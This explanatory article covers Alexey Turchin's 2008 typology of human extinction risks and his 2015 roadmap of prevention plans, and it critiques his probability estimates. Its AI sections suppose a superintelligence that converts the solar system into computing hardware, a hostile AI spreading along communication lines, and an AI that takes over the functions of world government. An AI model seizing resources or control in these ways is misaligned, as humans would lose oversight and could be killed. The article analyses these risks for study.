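# Alexey Turchin's "Structure of the Global Catastrophe" and his roadmap for preventing human extinction

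## The 2008 book on how humanity could die out

Alexey Turchin is a Moscow researcher who studies how humanity could become extinct and what might prevent it. In 2008 he published a Russian-language book on the subject, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe: Risks of Human Extinction in the XXI Century*. In 2015, writing as avturchin on the internet forum LessWrong, he added a one-page chart of ways to avert the outcome the book describes. (Peter Turchin, the historian of social cycles, is someone else.)

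Turchin uses "global catastrophe" to mean an event that ends in human extinction. English-language authors mostly use the phrase more loosely. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume by 25 specialists, apply it to anything that could bring death and destruction on a global scale, including some past wars and plagues. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The review *Extinction of the human species* therefore includes irrecoverable collapse, along with some dystopias in which people survive. A plague that killed half the world's people would be a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Ćirković. It would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered, and a global catastrophe in Turchin's sense only if the survivors died out too.

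Unfriendly AI is a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals or behaviour harm humanity, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Friendly AI is a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, built to act for humanity's good. It could also prevent the other catastrophes, which is why it matters so much to Turchin's later plans.

The literature he could draw on in 2008 was small. A history in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) traces the field's first wave to transhumanism, the movement that wants technology to carry people beyond their biological limits. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, wrote the paper that did most to start it, *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to a critical phase, and he listed machine intelligence and nanotechnology alongside the older threat of nuclear war. He also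 pointed out that trial and error doesn't work against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. In 2003 Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, published a popular book in which he gave civilisation roughly even odds of getting through the century. Turchin, among others, has quoted that figure as a probability of extinction, which is a stronger claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence in the Bostrom and Ćirković volume. He worried that a machine could destroy humanity because its builders made a mistake, without malice on anyone's part.

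Turchin translated Bostrom's paper into Russian, so he must have known it line by line. The translation, *Угрозы существованию человечества* ("Threats to the existence of humanity"), names him as translator at the end. One of its notes justifies studying the subject on the grounds that a million dollars could greatly enlarge research on existential risk, whereas the same sum spent on world peace would make almost no difference.

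Turchin's own book came out online as volume 2 of the series "Dialogues about the Future", edited by I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd. Bostrom contributed a short preface, whose English title, *Parenthetical Word* (2008), is probably a mistake for "introductory remarks", since the Russian phrase *vvodnoe slovo* can mean either. An English edition, *Structure of the global catastrophe*, followed from Lulu, a self-publishing company. The publication list of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, dates this edition to 2008. Other catalogues give about 2010, and the Oxford entry may repeat the year of the Russian original. Also in 2008, the Moscow publisher Evropa released Turchin's *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 more scenarios for the end of the world"), a 320-page paperback.

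Turchin was dissatisfied with the English edition, later saying that his attempts at translation "didn't work well" and that he was slowly turning the book's content into articles. English readers have therefore encountered its ideas mostly in his later writing, and some of those ideas had changed by then.

### The geologist and the list

While writing the book, Turchin asked a family friend, a geologist named Aranovich, to review it. They discussed a proposed scientific device that Ćirković had criticised as a possible danger to all life on Earth. Aranovich said his institute had worked out a simpler and cheaper version but had no money to build it. Turchin said it would be wise never to build one. He thought it could become the cheapest doomsday weapon in existence, suited to blackmailing the whole world.

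Turchin was most surprised by how easily he had come across this way to kill everyone. One acquaintance from outside the field knew of it but did not fully recognise it as such. Turchin wondered how many other ways scientists in other disciplines knew of.

One conversation is weak evidence. Nobody had built the device, and its power to kill everyone rested on a theoretical argument, so Turchin had found only a proposal that might be lethal. Someone who has just received a manuscript about extinction is also more likely than most to mention such a device. Part of the inference still holds, because Aranovich had no reason to classify the design as a danger, and a search of the literature on extinction would not have found it. Bostrom had allowed for such cases in 2002 by listing "something unforeseen" as a separate entry among the ways the world might end. Turchin wanted to shrink that category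 by identifying specific dangers within it.

"I like to create full exhaustive lists," Turchin wrote in 2015, when he published the result. His list of human extinction risks soon reached about 100 items, although he granted that not all of them were really dangerous. He then arranged them in a table, which he compared to the periodic table, and hoped it would help predict risks nobody had yet thought of.

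The two main variables in this typology map are the basic mechanism by which a risk would kill and the historical epoch in which it could happen. Turchin based the epochs on a model of the future proposed by Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, in which technology grows exponentially and produces "super technologies" around the middle of the 21st century. He also graded each risk as main, possible or hypothetical, and attached probabilities for 2030 and 2050 that he admitted were more or less arbitrary.

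The gaps in the table are supposed to help readers find missed risks. A reader takes a mechanism that already has an entry for the present and asks what it would look like with the technology of a later epoch. If the cell for that epoch is empty, either nothing belongs there or somebody has missed a risk. Mendeleev could also predict what a missing element should be like, because the chemical properties of the known elements recur in a regular order. No comparable regularity ties mechanisms of extinction to epochs, so the table can prompt a question but gives no reason to expect a particular answer. It also relies on Kurzweil's dates, so if the super technologies arrive early or late, whole columns move with them.

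The evidence for how closely the map follows the order of the book comes from Turchin himself. He said in 2015 that his charts had mostly the same content as his plain text but attracted more interest. He planned to rearrange the book so that each chapter would open with a chart and then explain it.

He asked readers to tell him which risks were missing. His rules were that they should send an idea privately if it was too dangerous to publish, and say only that it existed if they thought even a private description would raise the odds of extinction. He had offered prizes for improvements to his earlier chart of prevention methods, and they had helped. He offered none here because he did not want to encourage people to be too creative about new ways to die. The geologist had taught him that such ideas are already out in the open. An exhaustive public list collects them for everyone, including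 malicious people, and his rules reduce that problem but don't remove it.

### Collapse, extinction and risks that feed each other

A commenter on LessWrong objected that the map conflated human extinction with the collapse of civilisation. It listed resource depletion, which the commenter said could not kill everyone, and fascism, which they considered bad but not an existential risk. They added that one box seemed to describe a desirable future and that voluntary extinction was missing. That omission is odd, because the bibliography of the Bostrom paper Turchin had translated lists the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

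Turchin answered that the map was meant to show only extinction risks, but that collapse and dangerous systems of ideas make extinction more likely. He promised to move all such risks into a line at the bottom called "second level risks".

The reply concedes the point about layout but defends the substance, which is that risks can trigger or worsen one another, so a disaster that could not wipe out humanity by itself may do so in combination with others. Turchin has called this idea crucial and says he tried to explore it in the 2008 book. He has pointed readers to similar work in English. Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor traced a single chain of events that ends with the last human death. Seth Baum has studied "double catastrophes", such as a war or plague that stops a program of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to keep temperatures down. The suppressed warming then returns quickly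 and hits people who are already struggling with the first disaster. Turchin would add the simultaneous depletion of all natural resources, which he thinks becomes very unstable when it coincides with an acceleration of everything else.

Turchin gave his most concrete account of such a chain in later comments. After a collapse, he argues, survivors would live by scavenging what the old civilisation left behind, because that is easier than farming or manufacturing. Such an economy would shrink every year, leave people without useful skills and favour warlords who fight over the leftovers. He cites the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for its metal was often more profitable than running it. Some of the leftovers would be deadly. Firearms would remain plentiful for decades after the means to make anything useful had gone, and the pathogen or radioactive contamination that caused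 the collapse might also persist. If 99 percent of people died and the dogs did not, he adds, feral packs would eventually start hunting the survivors. People could then die faster than survivors could raise children, until nobody was left.

The Soviet comparison supports only part of this argument. People stripped factories in the 1990s because buyers outside the collapsing economy would pay for the scrap, and a worldwide collapse would leave no outside buyers. The countries concerned also recovered. But the example does show that people will dismantle productive capacity when they benefit individually, and Turchin's argument that collapse would lead to a long decline depends on this. Whether the decline would end in extinction depends on the most isolated groups, who would have few leftovers to fight over.

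A table shows the links between risks poorly, because it gives each risk one cell and has no arrows between them. Turchin once tried to draw all the links in a causal map that ran from the beginning of evolution, through the accumulation of human biases, to the end. The map was too tangled to read, and he concluded that causal maps with fewer than ten elements are easier for people to understand.

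### Why unfriendly AI ranks so high

In his book, Turchin ranks unfriendly AI among the leading risks. Most of the reasoning for this ranking was already available in Bostrom's paper and Yudkowsky's chapter.

The book begins with a forecast that superintelligent machines will arrive within the century it covers if technology follows something like Kurzweil's curve. Asteroids and supervolcanoes may be just as deadly, but they are so rare that they add little to the risk in any one century.

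The next step is from intelligence to physical power. Yudkowsky pictured a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and so does more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He imagined that once it could work out how chains of amino acids fold into proteins, it might need only about another week to obtain its own molecular machinery. He acknowledged that he had made this scenario up and that a smarter mind would presumably find a better route. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the London company DeepMind, largely solved the prediction of protein structures, and no such machinery followed. That counts against the example more than against the premise, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool that makes no plans.

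A superintelligence's power would be harmless if its goals were right. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It is following its instructions, which did not specify what to leave alone. This requires neither hatred nor a programming error in the ordinary sense.

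Yudkowsky thought few people would push a button they knew would destroy the world, so he was more worried about people who were confident that the button did something else. He thought this mistake was especially likely with AI. The field had a reputation for breaking its promises, which he blamed on how easily people suppose they understand intelligence. Stellar astronomers can't build a star either, he observed, but they aren't known for promising one and failing to deliver it. Bostrom added that the first mistake may be the last, in which case people can't make AI safe in the usual way, by letting a technology fail and then fixing it.

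In 2008 nearly all of this rested on argument rather than experiment, and accepting it did not settle how AI ranked against other risks. In 2002 Bostrom had listed the risks in rough order of probability, with badly programmed superintelligence below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Ranking AI above them requires much more trust than Bostrom then had in the forecast dates and in the inference that intelligence would lead to power.

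Turchin's confidence seems to have grown. In *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), Turchin and Mikhail Batin, a Russian campaigner for life extension, present the century as a choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe, forced by rapid technological advance. The choice between friendly and unfriendly AI is a narrower version of the same one. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2021), Turchin and David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, grade dangers by colour, following the Torino scale that astronomers use for asteroids. They rate AI red, nuclear war and nanotechnology orange, and asteroids green. By then Turchin was no longer thinking of a single runaway machine, and a classification he wrote with Denkenberger found the catastrophic risks of AI to be much more diverse than the public debate assumed.

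## The 2015 roadmap and its Plans A to D

By 2015 Turchin had his list of risks, but he knew of no comparable list of ways to prevent them, although many had been proposed. Yudkowsky wanted to build a friendly AI that would deal with every other danger. Bostrom wanted society to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. David Brin, a science-fiction writer, had described a "transparent society" in which everybody can watch everybody else, and the American judge Richard Posner favored law and economic incentives. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) complained that such ideas had no structure, which made it hard to choose among them or to know which had to come first.

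His answer was a one-page chart with an explanatory text. The plans run down the page from A to D, time runs across it, and each plan takes over if the one above it fails. Engineers use the same convention in nuclear safety. Turchin wants Plan A to act closest to the cause of the trouble, because that leaves a chance to try the others. For nuclear war, Plan A is to prevent the war, Plan B is to shoot down the missiles, and Plan C is to survive in shelters. People have to prepare all three in advance, because they can't build a missile shield after the missiles have been launched.

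Turchin wrote in 2015 that humanity has no good plan, because each plan has its own dangers and nobody knows how to implement it. He gave none of them more than a 10 percent chance of success. He drew the chart anyway because people can improve a poor plan, and even a poor plan may delay the catastrophe.

### The contest

Turchin (2015), in *Roadmap*, offered LessWrong readers 50 dollars for each way of preventing extinction that he had missed, up to 500 dollars in all. The offer was open until the end of the year. An idea had to be rational and consistent with modern science, and he had to endorse it. If two people had the same idea, the first to post it won. He hoped to avoid availability bias, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, by listing every known idea.

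Some prizes went to changes of wording or layout. One reader persuaded Turchin to write "resilient" instead of "robust", because a robust system carries on unchanged under stress while a resilient one adapts. Another suggested numbered steps instead of dates, and won again for proposing to teach children about extinction risks in school from the age of five and to burden dangerous research with paperwork and safety requirements. He also proposed executing anyone responsible for a global disaster, along with their family. Turchin pointed out that the disaster would kill those people anyway, but he kept a milder version, an international law that would punish people for raising the risk of extinction and reward them for lowering it.

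He rejected a suggestion to buy up the world's nuclear material, because people could still extract uranium from seawater. He said that paying gifted people to have more children might help if the catastrophe were two or three centuries away, but with 10 to 50 years left, he would rather find clever students and pay them to work on the problem.

Readers quickly noticed risks in several of the winning ideas. Turchin gave one prize for the idea of amateur biology groups that would spread knowledge of safe laboratory practice. Another reader objected that if anyone could engineer a pandemic in a garage, no amount of education would make that safe. The winner conceded that careless groups could be an extinction risk. Another winner, who had suggested promoting better translation and wider use of English, asked for a smaller award after realising that a single global culture might be more fragile.

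Turchin provided the money from what he earned selling art, and he spent twice what he had budgeted. He admitted that this put him in an awkward position, because he wanted every good idea for his map but had a reason to be stingy when paying for them.

By Turchin's later count, the public contributed 21 of the roughly 100 ideas he evaluated. Most of the 21 were in the block for decentralized monitoring, which also covers education, changes in values and broad social reform. He said this whole branch of Plan A emerged from the crowdsourcing contest in the summer of 2015. The bias towards it is understandable, since forum users don't command armies or negotiate treaties, and they tend to think of things that people like themselves could do.

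### Plan A: preventing the catastrophe

In the 2015 version, Plan A has four parts, which people could pursue in parallel. A1 is a global monitoring system, run either by an international authority (A1.1) or by citizens and networks (A1.2). A2 is friendly AI, A3 is greater resilience, and A4 is space colonization.

Turchin explains the need for monitoring with a simple model. A man-made catastrophe happens when a dangerous technology reaches a dangerous person, such as a terrorist who obtains a virus or a programmer who overrates his ability to control an AI. Prevention means keeping the two apart, which becomes harder as technology gets cheaper and more people can use it. Control also has to be equally strict everywhere, or dangerous work will move to the places where control is weakest.

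**A1.1, international control,** relies on suppression. Governments would begin with joint research, move on to international law and then set up a world authority for risk prevention. The last stage is what Turchin calls "active shields", advanced systems that would police other technologies as an immune system polices the body. *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2017), a later version of the chart with different numbering, lists more specific measures, including bans on particular technologies, a police force for extinction risks with a rapid-response centre, and a "nanoshield" against self-replicating robots too small to see.

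Turchin thinks this plan best suits nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with defence against asteroids. It is also the most familiar of the plans, with precedents in the American government's search for near-Earth asteroids and international cooperation against Ebola. Its weaknesses are that people are bad at uniting, that trying to unite them by force could start a world war, and that any centralized system can fail. Turchin later added that large institutions predict poorly and so tend to use too much force too late. His precedents are weaker than they look, because no country has to give up a weapon or a profitable technology to look for asteroids.

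**A1.2, decentralized monitoring,** relies on cooperation. Professionals would watch their colleagues, whistle-blowers would report dangerous projects, and anyone who found a new risk could claim a prize. Turchin describes this as watching for smoke instead of fire. He thinks it especially suits new dangers, because governments adapt to them slowly and someone in the same field may notice one years before an official does. He admits that the plan depends on forms of social organization that are "a little bit utopian".

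During the contest, Turchin asked whether a system of risk control could work without a central authority, as bitcoin works without a central bank. Local police might handle local terrorists, and local health authorities might stop outbreaks. He also gave a counterexample, a rogue state that sets out to build a doomsday machine or a virus for blackmail. A reader replied that the scientific community can work out what is dangerous without a central power, but thought that enforcement, which means changing what other people are able to do, does need one. Local groups might then have the job of keeping the central power from becoming a danger itself.

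Turchin answered with Brin's transparent society, in which volunteers would search the web and video feeds for terrorists. That would improve detection, which the reader had already granted, but not enforcement. Volunteers can discover a secret weapons laboratory without being able to close it. The bitcoin comparison fails for the same reason. The computers that keep bitcoin's records can block an invalid payment by refusing to record it, but a network's disapproval doesn't make a virus in a freezer any less deadly. Local police can make arrests, but they are backed by a state. By 2018 Turchin listed the plan's main problem as weak enforcement against actors who insist on secrecy and sovereignty.

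Under **A2, friendly AI,** researchers would first work out a theory of human values and of how an agent should make decisions. Supporters would raise money, persuade other AI developers to adopt the theory and try to slow down rival projects. Someone would then build a superintelligence that followed the theory, and it would become the dominant force on Earth and prevent the remaining risks. A more modest variant is the AI Nanny, an idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In Turchin's version, this is a limited system that watches for global dangers and holds back riskier technology, without improving itself.

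Turchin considers A2 the best defence against unfriendly AI, and later extended the claim to nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology, which he expects governments to be bad at anticipating. The plan assumes that a friendly AI can be built, and it does nothing about a nuclear war or an engineered virus that comes before the AI is ready. The AI's builders might also get no chance to correct their first mistake, as Bostrom had warned. Turchin noticed that the best tool for preventing catastrophe is also the main risk.

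**A3, resilience,** means making civilization harder for any catastrophe to destroy. The measures include reserves of food and seeds, critical systems that fail safely, and civil defence spread over many places. Turchin matched it to the risks of nuclear war and biotechnology. One reader recommended alternative foods, which people can produce when ordinary farming fails, as much cheaper than stockpiles. Turchin agreed to add them and offered ideas of his own, including turning oil into edible fat and planting all of Russia with potatoes, which he estimated would feed 30 billion people. The reader replied that in a nuclear winter the potatoes might have to grow in the tropics, where they might not withstand the ultraviolet light coming through a damaged ozone layer. Turchin rates A3 as marginal in most scenarios and values it mainly for supporting the other plans.

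**A4, space colonization,** would put some people out of reach of a catastrophe on Earth. It would start with space stations, then settlements on the Moon and Mars, and later self-replicating robots might make other planets habitable. It works well against an asteroid, which can hit only one planet. Turchin objects that a hostile AI could travel along communication lines, that missiles could follow the colonists, and that a slow-acting biological weapon would spread to the colonies despite the distance. He had in mind something like AIDS, which people can carry for years without knowing it. Colonization will also take a long time, and large spacecraft could crash or be used as weapons.

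### Surviving, leaving traces and desperate measures

Plan B assumes that the catastrophe will happen and is meant to help a small group survive it. The refuges would be underground bunkers, converted submarines and remote islands, where trained crews would take turns staying, with a textbook for rebuilding civilization. Turchin later studied several of these refuges in detail. Large shelters are expensive and easy to destroy, and small ones offer weak protection. Builders of either kind also have to guess what kind of disaster is coming.

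A reader's contest entry proposed improving the guess with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices indicate how likely the events are. The markets would show which catastrophes deserve preparation. Turchin rejected them because most people have strange ideas about extinction, and those ideas would dominate the prices. Another reader doubted that markets can measure very small probabilities. Turchin did reward the entry's other proposal, to prepare for the most probable disaster. He reasoned that refuges can protect against germs and radiation but not against AI or nanotechnology, and that a pandemic now looked more likely than a nuclear war, so refuges against disease should come first.

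Plan C would leave a record of humanity that, if nobody survives, a later civilization might find and perhaps use to bring humans back. The record could take forms such as buried time capsules, very durable disks and a store on the Moon. Turchin also included radio messages to other stars in this plan. Such messages might attract hostile aliens, so he thought people should send them only if everything else failed, but by then there may be nobody left to send them. Plan C could apply to any kind of disaster that spares the record, though Turchin calls its chances almost symbolic.

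Plan D collects the improbable ideas. People might ask aliens for help or, if the world is a simulation, negotiate with whoever runs it. They might also trust in "quantum immortality", the speculation that some observer always survives in some branch of reality. These ideas aren't tied to a particular danger, and they are weak because each depends on an assumption with little or no evidence. Turchin included the scientific study of dreams that supposedly foretell the future, but left out time travel as too fantastic.

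Turchin also listed "bad plans", which would raise the risk they are supposed to reduce. His examples include depopulation by war or disease, giving up dangerous science altogether, limiting human intelligence, and stopping research on extinction risks in the hope that the problem will go away. Depopulation might save resources and make people easier to control, but it would require releasing something like the plague that the other plans are meant to prevent.

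Some good plans differ only slightly from bad ones. A ban on one technology belongs to A1.1, but a ban on all dangerous science is a bad plan. The roadmap also included the idea that a smaller catastrophe, such as a local nuclear war, might unite humanity against larger ones. Taking advantage of a disaster that has already happened is defensible. A reader proposed something similar in the contest, but then explained that he meant disasters people would cause on purpose, which is one of the bad plans.

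### Five steps to an indestructible civilization

The chart's horizontal axis shows when things should happen, and Turchin first marked it with dates. One contestant warned him that exact dates suggest false confidence, and that AI in particular could arrive much sooner or later than he assumed, which would upset everything else on the chart. Turchin then gave the steps more weight but kept some dates. The later chart still puts low-technology defence between 2025 and 2050 and high-technology defence in the following half-century.

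Turchin thinks the steps fit international control best. An engineered virus can serve as an example. In step 1, researchers try to understand the risk and develop a theory of prevention. They would establish which changes would enable a virus to kill everyone, and who could make those changes. Step 2 is preparation, in which campaigners win public support, governments provide the money, and laboratories for detecting new diseases are built. Turchin insists that step 2 cannot succeed without step 1. In this example, that is because a treaty has to specify what it forbids.

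Step 3 uses existing technology. A strengthened United Nations bans dangerous experiments, inspectors visit laboratories, and cameras watch the most sensitive ones. Turchin regards such measures as realistic but limited. They cost less and can start early, so they protect people for longer, but inspectors cannot find undeclared laboratories. Step 4 introduces advanced systems, such as a worldwide "bioshield" that would detect an unfamiliar pathogen anywhere and respond before it spread. Turchin expects such measures to end most risks but create some of their own. For example, a system that can release a countermeasure worldwide could also release a harmful one by mistake.

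Step 5 is an "indestructible" civilization, a term Turchin takes from the Russian author A. Kononov. Such a civilization has a close to zero chance of suffering a global catastrophe and can last indefinitely. Even a risk of one in a thousand per year would leave civilization only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, so step 5 requires the risk to be far smaller and to stay small.

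The other plans also follow these steps, but less neatly. Resilience has no real sequence, and Turchin conceded that its blocks are more like themes. Friendly AI has no low-technology version. In step 3 of that plan, its supporters would slow down everyone else trying to build strong AI.

### Who would control the Earth

Turchin recommends starting nearly all the good plans at once, because they hardly interfere with one another in their early stages. One team can work on the theory of friendly AI while another digs a bunker and a third drafts a treaty, each seeking its own funding. The plans also complement one another over time, with international control used to manage risks in the years before strong AI exists. No central planner is necessary at this point. Turchin expects independent actors, each with a personal vision of how to save the world, to cover the whole range of plans. He gives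 Elon Musk's interest in both safe AI and a Mars colony as an example.

Turchin expected trouble when one of the plans has to be used to govern the planet. He named a super-UN, an AI, an alliance of strong nations, a single country, a genius hacker and a decentralized network of citizens as candidates, only one of which can have the final word. He called this question a major global risk in itself, because many would-be world rulers might fight over it. If money ran short, people would have to concentrate on one plan even earlier. Turchin asked who would make that choice, but did not offer an answer.

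The conflict may start sooner than he suggests. Slowing down rival AI projects requires power over other people before the superintelligence that is supposed to supply that power exists. A private group could try persuasion, but to stop a determined government it would need something like the world authority of A1.1, or have to become one. Turchin came close to this conclusion during the contest, when a reader urged him to address the general faults of the world system, such as arms races and the overuse of shared resources. He answered that he did not know how to do that without controlling most of the world, "which returns us to plan A1".

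Turchin expected the two strongest plans, world government and friendly AI, to merge in practice. Governments would computerize their work, and AI would gradually take over the functions of a world government. He later reasoned that preventing catastrophes requires control, which depends mainly on correctly predicting what people and technologies will do, and that a powerful AI is best at this because prediction is information processing. An effective international authority would therefore keep handing more of its work to machines, while an AI tasked with preventing every catastrophe would need the authority's worldwide reach. Either way, the result would be a global surveillance system run by some form of AI, which could be a single superintelligence, a network of AIs, or a narrower program connected to a great many sensors.

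The argument is more persuasive about surveillance than about government. A better forecast can help an authority recognize that a laboratory is dangerous, but somebody still has to decide how much danger justifies closing it, and people disagree about that even when they accept the same forecast. A merger would also weaken the protection that Turchin hoped to get from having several plans. While the plans are separate, a friendly AI might make up for a failed world government, or a government might restrain a faulty AI. After a merger, an error in the AI's goals would also be an error in the government's, and no outside authority would be left to correct it.

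## The estimated chances of each plan, and the objections

In the roadmap he published in 2015, Turchin gave each plan a chance of success, which he defined as the probability that the plan would prevent a global catastrophe if nobody carried out any other plan and the catastrophe were otherwise certain. A 10 percent chance means that if ten civilizations were heading for extinction and each had only this plan, about one would escape.

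| Plan | Chance in 2015 | Turchin's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A1.1, international control | 10% | Needs no technology or institution of an unknown kind, but people are bad at uniting and centralized systems fail |
| A1.2, decentralized monitoring | 10% | Depends on new and slightly utopian forms of management |
| A2, friendly AI | 10% | May be impossible, carries its own risks and cannot stop a disaster that comes first |
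| A3, resilience | 1% | Makes only a marginal difference in most scenarios |
| A4, space colonization | 1% | Will take too long and offers no protection from hostile AI, missiles or slow diseases |
| B, refuges | 1% | Large shelters are easy targets, small ones are weak, and the type of disaster is unknown |
| C and D, traces and improbable ideas | 0.001% | Almost symbolic |

The first figure, 10 percent, combines the chance that people create a world authority with the chance that it then works. Disunity might prevent them from ever creating one, and a centralized system can still fail once built. So the figure could describe an authority that would work well but will probably never exist, or one that will probably exist but work poorly. Diplomacy would help in the first case and better design in the second.

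In 2018 Turchin gave just three figures, under the same condition: 10 percent for some version of Plan A, 1 percent for Plan B and less than 0.01 percent for Plan C. He had by then moved resilience and space colonization into Plan B, so its 1 percent covered more than Plan B had before. The Plan A figure may be the chance of any single version, as in 2015, or of all the versions together, which would be much more pessimistic.

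### What the plans add up to

Turchin hoped that the most effective prevention plan would reduce the risk of extinction tenfold. He took his starting figure, a 50 percent risk by the end of the century, from other authors. By his estimates, a single plan with a 10 percent chance of success would reduce that risk only to 45 percent. He did not estimate the combined effect of all the plans, so the calculation that follows is not his.

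If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that every one of them fails is the product of their separate chances of failure. Three plans fail 90 percent of the time and three fail 99 percent of the time, while C and D are too small to matter:

0.9³ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.71

At least one plan would therefore succeed about 29 percent of the time, reducing the 50 percent risk to about 35 percent. To reduce the risk tenfold, to 5 percent, at least one plan would have to succeed 90 percent of the time. If the lesser plans' success rates stayed the same, each of the three main plans would need a success rate of about 53 percent to achieve this.

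Dropping the assumption of independence would not bring the remaining risk close to the level Turchin hopes for. In the worst case, the weaker plans would work only in situations where the best plan also worked, so the combined chance of success would be 10 percent and the remaining risk 45 percent. In the best case, each plan would work only where all the others failed, so the chances would add up to 33 percent and the remaining risk would be about 34 percent.

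Some overlap is likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in the same conditions, the chance stays at 10 percent. One shared cause they consider is that people may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system. The same problem threatens all three of Turchin's main plans. A world authority, a monitoring network and a cautious AI project all need powerful governments and companies to accept sacrifices and limits, and one government or company that refuses could defeat all three.

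Turchin estimates that each of his main plans has only a 10 percent chance of success. At those odds, even ten independent plans would have about a 35 percent chance of all failing.

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a well-known mistake of this kind. In 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of several stages, and multiplied the chances together. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the later ones improve. Similarly, a catastrophe that has got past one plan is probably harder than average for the next plan to stop.

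The plans would do better than calculated if they raised each other's chances. International control might give researchers more time to make AI friendly, and Turchin thought that even space colonies, bunkers and time capsules could make people more aware of the danger. If such help doubled the chances of the three main plans to 20 percent each, the combined chance would be about 50 percent and the remaining risk about 25 percent, a large gain but still far from tenfold.

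Conflict between plans over money or control of the planet would lower the combined figure, possibly to below 10 percent. A war between rival projects could raise the risk above the original 50 percent.

In 2018 Turchin considered three strategies for dealing with these interactions: putting everything into one plan, working on all of them separately, or choosing a few that help one another. He thought the first made sense if one plan was more useful than all the others combined, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view of friendly AI. No plan meets that condition on the 2015 estimates alone, since each main plan has a 10 percent chance and the chances of the other plans add up to 23 percent.

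### Whether prevention is worth more than survival

A chance of success does not settle how useful a plan is. In the 2018 article, Turchin proposed to measure usefulness by how much a plan changes the total probability of catastrophe for each dollar spent. His method has three main components:

- the chance that the plan succeeds if people carry it out
- its opportunity cost, which he defines as the probability that it will stop other plans from working (giving up advanced technology, for example, would rule out space colonization)
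- its collateral risk, the probability that the plan itself causes a global catastrophe, for example if a world government becomes a reckless dictatorship or a friendly AI starts a war with other AIs

Turchin also listed the deaths a plan would cause, the time and money it would take, its side benefits, and the strength of the evidence that it is needed. He expected these to influence whether decision makers adopt the plan, and suggested combining them into a probability that it will be carried out.

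He gave no figures for opportunity cost or collateral risk, which could reverse the ranking. If the initial risk is 50 percent, a plan with a 10 percent chance of working raises humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 55 percent. If the plan also has a 9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the whole gain disappears. If that chance is 8 percent, the plan does about as much good as a refuge that has a 1 percent chance of working and no side effects. Turchin's published chances don't reflect this problem because he defined them for a catastrophe that is otherwise certain, so no plan could raise the risk.

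Turchin nevertheless claimed that the causal order of the plans is also their order of usefulness, because preventing a catastrophe is simpler than surviving one, and more likely to work. Later in the article he wrote that Plan B may in certain situations be more likely to work than Plan A, and may achieve more for the money. His example was using nuclear submarines as refuges, which he thought would create no additional risk. He estimated the cost at $1 million to $100 billion, depending on how ambitious the project was.

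Global warming is another exception. Turchin's Plan A is to cut carbon emissions, which requires many countries to agree. Plan B is to remove carbon from the atmosphere, perhaps by fertilizing the ocean so that it absorbs more. He thought Plan B might be much easier and have the higher expected utility. But he also thought that choosing it would mean abandoning Plan A, which is closer to the cause of the problem, and that even talking about Plan B discourages people from cutting emissions.

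So the claim holds at most as a rule of thumb. The causal order is a good guide to what should happen first, since nobody needs a refuge until prevention has failed. It is a much weaker guide to what people should fund first, because Turchin wants every plan ready in advance.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a better way to divide the money. A disaster causes extinction only if three layers of defence fail: people don't prevent it, don't stop it from becoming global, and don't recover from it. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of these failures, so halving any one of them halves the total. They therefore recommend asking which probability can be halved the most times with the money available. With a large asteroid, for instance, people may be able to do little between the impact and the worldwide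 damage, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. The cheap improvements to a layer run out as spending on it rises, so a large budget should usually cover all three.

Applied to Turchin's 2018 figures, this reasoning gives Plan B much more weight than its 1 percent chance suggests. If Plans A and B are independent, the chance that both fail is 89.1 percent. Raising Plan A's chance of success from 10 to 11 percent lowers that to 88.1 percent, and raising Plan B's from 1 to 2 percent lowers it to 88.2 percent. An extra percentage point is worth almost the same in either plan, so money should go to the plan where that point costs less. However, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between the layers, which caused all the difficulty in the global warming example.

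One comparison favours preparing to survive. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger and his colleagues compared spending on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, with spending on AI safety. They ran a model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. One version gave between about 84 and 98 percent confidence that the foods do more long-term good per dollar. That contradicts a general rule of prevention first, but the confidence depends partly on surveyed researchers' opinions about events that have never happened. Denkenberger has also spent years promoting such foods.

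### What the percentages mean

A reader of Turchin's map of extinction risks asked him how he had arrived at the probabilities for 2030 and 2050. Turchin replied that probability means something different here, because extinction is a unique event that by definition leaves no observers. He said the best anyone can do is show the relative stakes of the various scenarios. He wrote that the digits were "more or less arbitrary" but had to show that the risks were high and growing, and totaled about 50 percent. He supported the total with Rees's estimate of 50 percent in 100 years and a figure of 30 percent in 200 years, which he attributed to the philosopher John Leslie.

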